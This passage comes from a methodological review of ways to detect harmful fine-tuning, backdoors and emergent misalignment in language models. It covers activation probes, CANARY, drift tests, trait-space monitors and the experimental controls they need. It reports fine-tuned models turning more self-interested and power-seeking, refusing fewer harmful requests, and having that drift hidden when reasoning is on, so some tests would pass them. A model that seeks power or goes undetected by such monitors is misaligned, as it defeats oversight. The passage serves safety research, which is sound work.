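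The same experiment suggests caution about the 29.5%. The researchers trained each probe on a clean model and then applied it to damaged copies, where it still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones fairly well (AUROCs from 0.750 to 0.995). But at the original threshold, accuracy was 60% or less in 49 of the 72 cases, because fine-tuning had shifted all the scores together. Wang, Wei and colleagues report only accuracy, and HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so a similar shift could explain part of their drop. A new threshold would recover that part of the drop, but it would help less with harmless requests that have the form of harmful ones, which the probes also score highly.

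These percentages don't predict how often twins would fail, because a corrupted twin learns to write text rather than assign labels, and it starts with everything the original model knows about harm. But twins can fail for the same reason. When two datasets differ in both harm and form, training can pick up either difference, and more data from the same sources won't show which one it picked up.

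### CANARY and the attempt to filter out style

A tester could try to remove differences in style before measuring anything, as Parekh (2026) does in *CANARY*. The method is for cases where someone may have slipped harmful examples into a fine-tuning dataset. The auditor has the model from before and after fine-tuning, along with 10 to 30 prompts on the relevant subject. For each prompt x, the auditor takes both models' activations at the last token in a middle layer and subtracts them:

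Δh(x) = h_after(x) − h_before(x)

A sparse autoencoder trained on the earlier model encodes this difference as features. CANARY sets some of the features to zero (the mask), decodes the rest and squares the length of the result:

S(x) = ‖Dec(mask(Enc(Δh(x))))‖²

The mask removes the features whose activity falls most when the auditor amplifies the difference between the models. Parekh found that these features are active on most text, and interpreted them as representing formatting, punctuation and tone. CANARY keeps features that are normally almost inactive, some of which became 15 to 96 times more active under amplification.

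Suppose harmful training changes a style feature by 3 and a content feature by 1, while harmless training changes them by 3 and 0.1. If the features are independent directions of equal length and the score is the sum of the squared changes, the unfiltered scores are 10 and 9.01, which are hard to tell apart. Removing the style feature reduces them to 1 and 0.01.

Parekh fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on medical advice that was 1% to 20% harmful and compared its scores with those of a copy trained on clean medical advice. The AUROC was 1.000 at every percentage of harmful advice, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.997 to 1.000 at 1%. It stayed at 1.000 when Parekh rewrote the harmful advice in reassuring clinical language, but was about 0.5 when Parekh replaced the harmful examples with a harmless legal persona or with random tokens.

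The score appears to track harm in the two-by-two test, but the legal persona differs from the harmful data in topic as well as harm. Training on legal text may have less effect on a model's activations when it reads a medical prompt. A better-controlled test would also include harmless medical advice with the same stylistic quirks as the harmful advice. The specificity test also used only one kind of harm and one small model, with 0.5 billion parameters.

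The experiment also can't show that the filter made CANARY specific to harm, because Parekh doesn't report the unfiltered difference for the harmless fine-tunes. If the unfiltered score also had an AUROC of 1.000 after harmful training and 0.5 after harmless training, the filter contributed nothing. Parekh tested the unfiltered difference only on a separate task, recognising harmful prompts, where it had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.96 for CANARY. A simple divergence between the two models' output probabilities also reached 0.96, without an autoencoder. On the main task, the AUROC stayed at 1.000 over a wide range of numbers of masked features, which may mean that the mask hardly mattered.

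The separation also barely grew with the amount of harmful data. Parekh reports a Cohen's d (the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation) of 3.28 when 1% of the data was harmful and 3.67 when 20% was. If the score measured harm, the separation would normally grow more than that, unless the standard deviation grew at the same rate as the difference between the averages.

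Parekh's formula for the smallest detectable share assumes that the score rises in proportion to the harmful share. With the printed values for Qwen (a rise of about 25 per unit of contamination and a standard deviation of 0.59), 1% harmful data would raise the score by 0.25, or 0.42 standard deviations. The AUROC would be about 0.62 instead of the reported 1.000. So either the formula is wrong for this model, or the score responds to something that is already fully present at 1%.

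Performance also varied with the model and the training method. Two of the three other small models had AUROCs of at least 0.95, but SmolLM2-1.7B reached only about 0.82. Fine-tuning Qwen with a rank-4 LoRA adapter lowered the AUROC to between 0.82 and 0.86.

CANARY needs no labelled prompts, but it does need comparable data known to be clean, because it sets its alarm threshold at the average score after clean fine-tuning plus two standard deviations.

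The claim that the harm did not show in the model's answers below 7.5% contamination is also uncertain, because the test of amplified answers used only 30 prompts. If 3% of a model's answers were harmful, a set of 30 answers would have about a 40% chance of containing no harmful ones.

### Drift at known doses

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) varied the amount of harmful training data and measured the effect on behaviour and activations. Every training set contained the same 6,000 medical questions, and only the share with subtly harmful answers changed. Kaplan compared each copy of the model with a matched control trained only on correct answers.

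The main test used 30 questions about self-interest, each in six wordings, to check whether a model declines resources, access or influence its task doesn't require. Kaplan first compared two sets of answers from the same model. In 40 such comparisons, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero twice, the number expected by chance.

The next test was a positive control, which checks that the method detects a change known to be there. Qwen3.5-9B gave the aligned answer 96.6% of the time after training on correct advice and 84.5% after training on harmful advice alone, a drop of 12 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 17).

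Kaplan then tested intermediate shares of harmful data. Qwen3.5-9B can reason before it answers, and Kaplan tested it with reasoning on and off. The last column shows movement along an activation direction associated with power-seeking, as a percentage of the movement at 100% harmful data.

| Harmful share | Change in aligned answers, reasoning on | Change in aligned answers, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | Power-seeking reading |
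|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points | 8% | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 points | −15.0 points | 25% | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 points | −30.4 points | 42% | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 points | −36.1 points | 51% | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 points | −42.9 points | 54% | 100% |

With reasoning on, Kaplan found no detectable change in self-interest until 90% of the training data was harmful. With reasoning off, the same copies changed steadily as that share rose, although the drop at 25% was within the margin of error. A developer who tested only with reasoning on would have passed a copy trained on 75% harmful advice.

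Letting that copy reason for 256 tokens hid about four-fifths of the change. The reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers, so the model doesn't seem to have been concealing a bad intention. Perhaps the fine-tuning examples contained no reasoning and mainly changed how the model answers directly.

The activations would have given a warning, but not one specific to harmful training. Training on correct medical advice alone moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as adding harmful content then did, without making the model's answers more self-interested. If an auditor used the original model as the clean copy, about two-thirds of the measured difference would therefore come from ordinary medical fine-tuning.

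However, training on correct advice also made the model refuse fewer harmful requests. With reasoning off, its refusal rate fell by 31 percentage points, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell by 19 points after the same training. Some of the movement in the activations may therefore reflect a real loss of safety. Comparing the harmful-advice copy with the correct-advice copy isolates what the harmful advice adds, but it hides this loss because both copies share it. Kaplan detected the loss by also testing the original model.

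Kaplan also found a difference that would be a poor safety signal. The original Qwen almost never ran out of tokens before answering, while the correct-advice copy did so at least once on 30% of the questions and the harmful-advice copy on 40%. This shows that someone has fine-tuned the model, but is only weak evidence about whether the data was harmful.

### A copy trained to disagree with itself

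*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector designed to separate harmful changes in data from benign ones. It works with models that predict labels for the rows of a table after seeing some labelled examples, not with language models. A change is harmful if it makes the predictions less accurate, and benign if the data looks different but the predictions are no less accurate.

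Their method, CALD, briefly fine-tunes the model's last part to minimise

L = L_anchor + β · L_disagree

L_anchor is low when the copy labels some familiar rows correctly. L_disagree is low when the copy's predictions for a new batch of rows differ from the model's earlier predictions. If the new rows resemble the familiar ones, lowering one loss raises the other, and L_anchor stays high. If the new rows are different enough, the copy can lower both losses, so L_anchor drops. CALD raises an alarm if L_anchor falls below nearly all the values from K trial runs on familiar data.

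Nguyen and colleagues prove that if the chosen false-alarm level is a, the actual false-alarm rate is at most a + 1/(K + 1), where K is the number of trial runs. With a = 5% and K = 99, the limit is 6%. But this guarantee covers only new data from the same distribution as the old, so it doesn't limit false alarms after a benign change. The evidence on benign changes comes from experiments. Across 14 datasets, CALD matched or beat 15 other methods on harmful changes and gave the best trade-off on benign ones. Their proof that L_anchor drops applies only to extreme changes. They checked its condition on ten datasets, and none met it.

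### Controls for a convincing study

A study of twins needs five controls to show that its score measures harm.

| Control | Mistake it rules out |
|---|---|
| Matched control twin | Taking the effects of fine-tuning, topic or format for harm |
| Random perturbation of equal size | Crediting a particular correction with what any disturbance would do |
| New kinds of harm | Taking recognition of one dataset for recognition of harm |
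| Comparison within a prompt | Taking differences between prompts for differences between answers |
| Check that the test could detect an effect | Taking an insensitive test for evidence of safety |

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) report the clearest test with a matched control in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, whose code Kaplan used for the readings from activations. They find a direction for each of seven traits, such as honesty and power-seeking, by comparing a model's activations under prompts that express the trait with those under prompts that contradict it. During fine-tuning, they measure how far the model's activations move along each direction on 115 neutral prompts. A separate program, trained on earlier fine-tuning runs, uses the seven measurements to predict how often the model will give misaligned answers, and raises an alarm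 if the prediction exceeds 6%.

The matched test compared copies of four models trained on dangerous advice about extreme sports with copies trained on safe answers to the same questions. The safe training moved Llama 72% as far as the dangerous training did, and Qwen 65% as far, so distance alone would be a poor measure of harm. But the two kinds of training produced different patterns across the seven traits. The monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 0.9% of the safe ones. This is compatible with Kaplan's finding that a single reading isn't specific, because the monitor had learned to combine all seven.

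The controls also need checking. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) pairs almost every harmful dataset with a control that has the same prompts, subject and format. Most controls barely changed the models' behaviour, and all but one shifted it by 0.090 or less on the paper's scale. The exception was Ministral-3-14B trained on secure code, which shifted by 0.275, more than the average of 0.233 for the harmful datasets. A tester who used that model as the clean copy without checking it could have missed harm.

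The corrupted and clean copies also have to be matched on amount of training. *SilentCall* (2026) looks for backdoors in AI agents by measuring how much fine-tuning changed the distribution of their weights. The backdoored copies had changed more than the benign ones in every weight matrix measured. Longer training can also change weights more, but *SilentCall* found that 100 extra steps multiplied the benign change by only about 1.05, too little to explain the gap. A difference in style and format, such as the one in EleutherAI's control data, can be fixed by rewriting the data. The opposite-belief copies of o3 come close to an ideal match, since their documents differ mainly in which party wants what.

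Comparing an intervention with a random perturbation shows how much of its effect is specific to what it targets. *ForeSight* (2026) describes a direction in a model's activations associated with harmful answers. Moving the activations away from this direction lowered the rate of harmful answers from 79.3% to 70.0%. Moving them along a random direction lowered it to 74.4%, slightly more than half as much. Without this comparison, a reader might credit the whole drop to removing "harm". Parekh reports that suppressing features identified by CANARY had a much larger effect, cutting harmful answers from 70% to 10%, but doesn't compare this with suppressing the same number of random features. Bendre and colleagues used the same kind of control and concluded that some corrections during decoding were no better than noise.

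Nghiem and colleagues replaced their seven safety-related traits with seven random directions, and separately with seven style directions for qualities such as formality, humour and verbosity. On new fine-tuning datasets, the monitor missed 43.9% of dangerous checkpoints with random directions and 36.9% with style directions, compared with 1.8% with the safety-related traits. This is good evidence that the choice of directions matters. But these datasets weren't matched pairs, and the matched-pair experiment, which controls best for topic, didn't test style directions.

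The same monitor missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints when the researchers left all harmful professional advice out of its training data, and 68.0% when they also left out the extreme-sports data. The remaining data contained few clearly misaligned models, so the monitor may have lacked examples of severe harm in general rather than of a particular subject. Either way, an auditor can't assume that the 1.8% applies to an unfamiliar fault. The result on Kaplan's second topic was more encouraging. Training on risky instead of prudent financial advice made Llama 41 percentage points less likely to give the aligned answer on self-interest.

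Comparing two answers to the same prompt removes the part of D that depends only on the prompt. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses pairs of equal length and calculates

margin = average log p(misaligned answer) − average log p(aligned answer)

Even this margin can rise without the misaligned answer becoming more likely. Suppose fine-tuning leaves a misaligned answer's log-probability at −50 and lowers the aligned answer's from −40 to −45. The margin rises by 5, but the aligned answer may have become less likely just because the model now prefers another wording. The researchers therefore report the misaligned answer's log-probability separately where they can. Haseeb and Tahir also warn that a change in preference between two fixed answers doesn't directly measure how often a model writes bad ones, which they measured separately by sampling answers.

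When a study finds no effect, its readers need to know how large an effect it could have missed. Kaplan calculates

minimum detectable change = 2.8 × standard error

The smallest change in self-interest that the test would detect 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, was about 3 percentage points with reasoning on and 6.5 to 11 points for Llama or for Qwen with reasoning off. Rare behaviour requires far more data. A tester would need about 4,000 independent answers from each model to distinguish a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%.

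Kaplan also gives a bound for each negative result. With reasoning on, the copy trained on 75% harmful data was within 3 percentage points of the control on self-interest. With reasoning off, the test could have missed a drop of about 9 points in the 25% copy. The 75% copy changed greatly with reasoning off, so each bound applies only to the conditions tested. More answers also won't reveal a fault that the prompts don't trigger, which is probably why two methods missed a Gemma model's planted assumption that its user was a woman.

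Comparing a model with itself, as Kaplan and Kassem and colleagues did, is a useful extra check, but it can't replace a matched control twin.

### The controls applied to the main methods

| Method | Controls in place | Most useful addition |
|---|---|---|
| DExperts | Clean twin from the same source of comments; same prompts with and without steering | Random changes to the logits, of equal size |
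| BaDExpert | Copies trained on right and wrong labels; many kinds of backdoor | A copy with random damage of equal size |
| EleutherAI's borrowed reasoning | Known exploits, so the test could detect an effect | Control training in the same style and format |
| Opposite-belief copies | Matched documents; the same tasks for both copies | For a small gap, a check that the copies hold the planted beliefs |
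| Logit-difference amplification | Known faults; the same prompts for both models | Equal amplification of a harmless fine-tune |
| Minder and colleagues' activation averages | Known training subjects; the same text for both models | A matched control twin |
| OpenAI's toxic persona feature | Copies trained on correct answers; a second kind of fault | Models that played no part in choosing the feature |
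| WeightWatch | Known triggers; a measured false-alarm rate on ordinary chats | A harmless fine-tune on a narrow subject |
| CANARY | Clean fine-tune on the same subject; harmless persona and random tokens | The unfiltered score on the harmless fine-tunes; a second kind of harm |
| Trait-space monitoring | Matched answers; random and style directions; new kinds of harm | Random and style directions on the matched answers |

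Some of these additions would require little extra work. Parekh could calculate the unfiltered score from activations that CANARY already uses, and Nghiem and colleagues could apply their random and style directions to checkpoints they have already trained. A matched control twin requires another round of fine-tuning and, often, new data. Testing on new kinds of harm is the hardest to complete, because testers can include only the kinds that someone has thought of.
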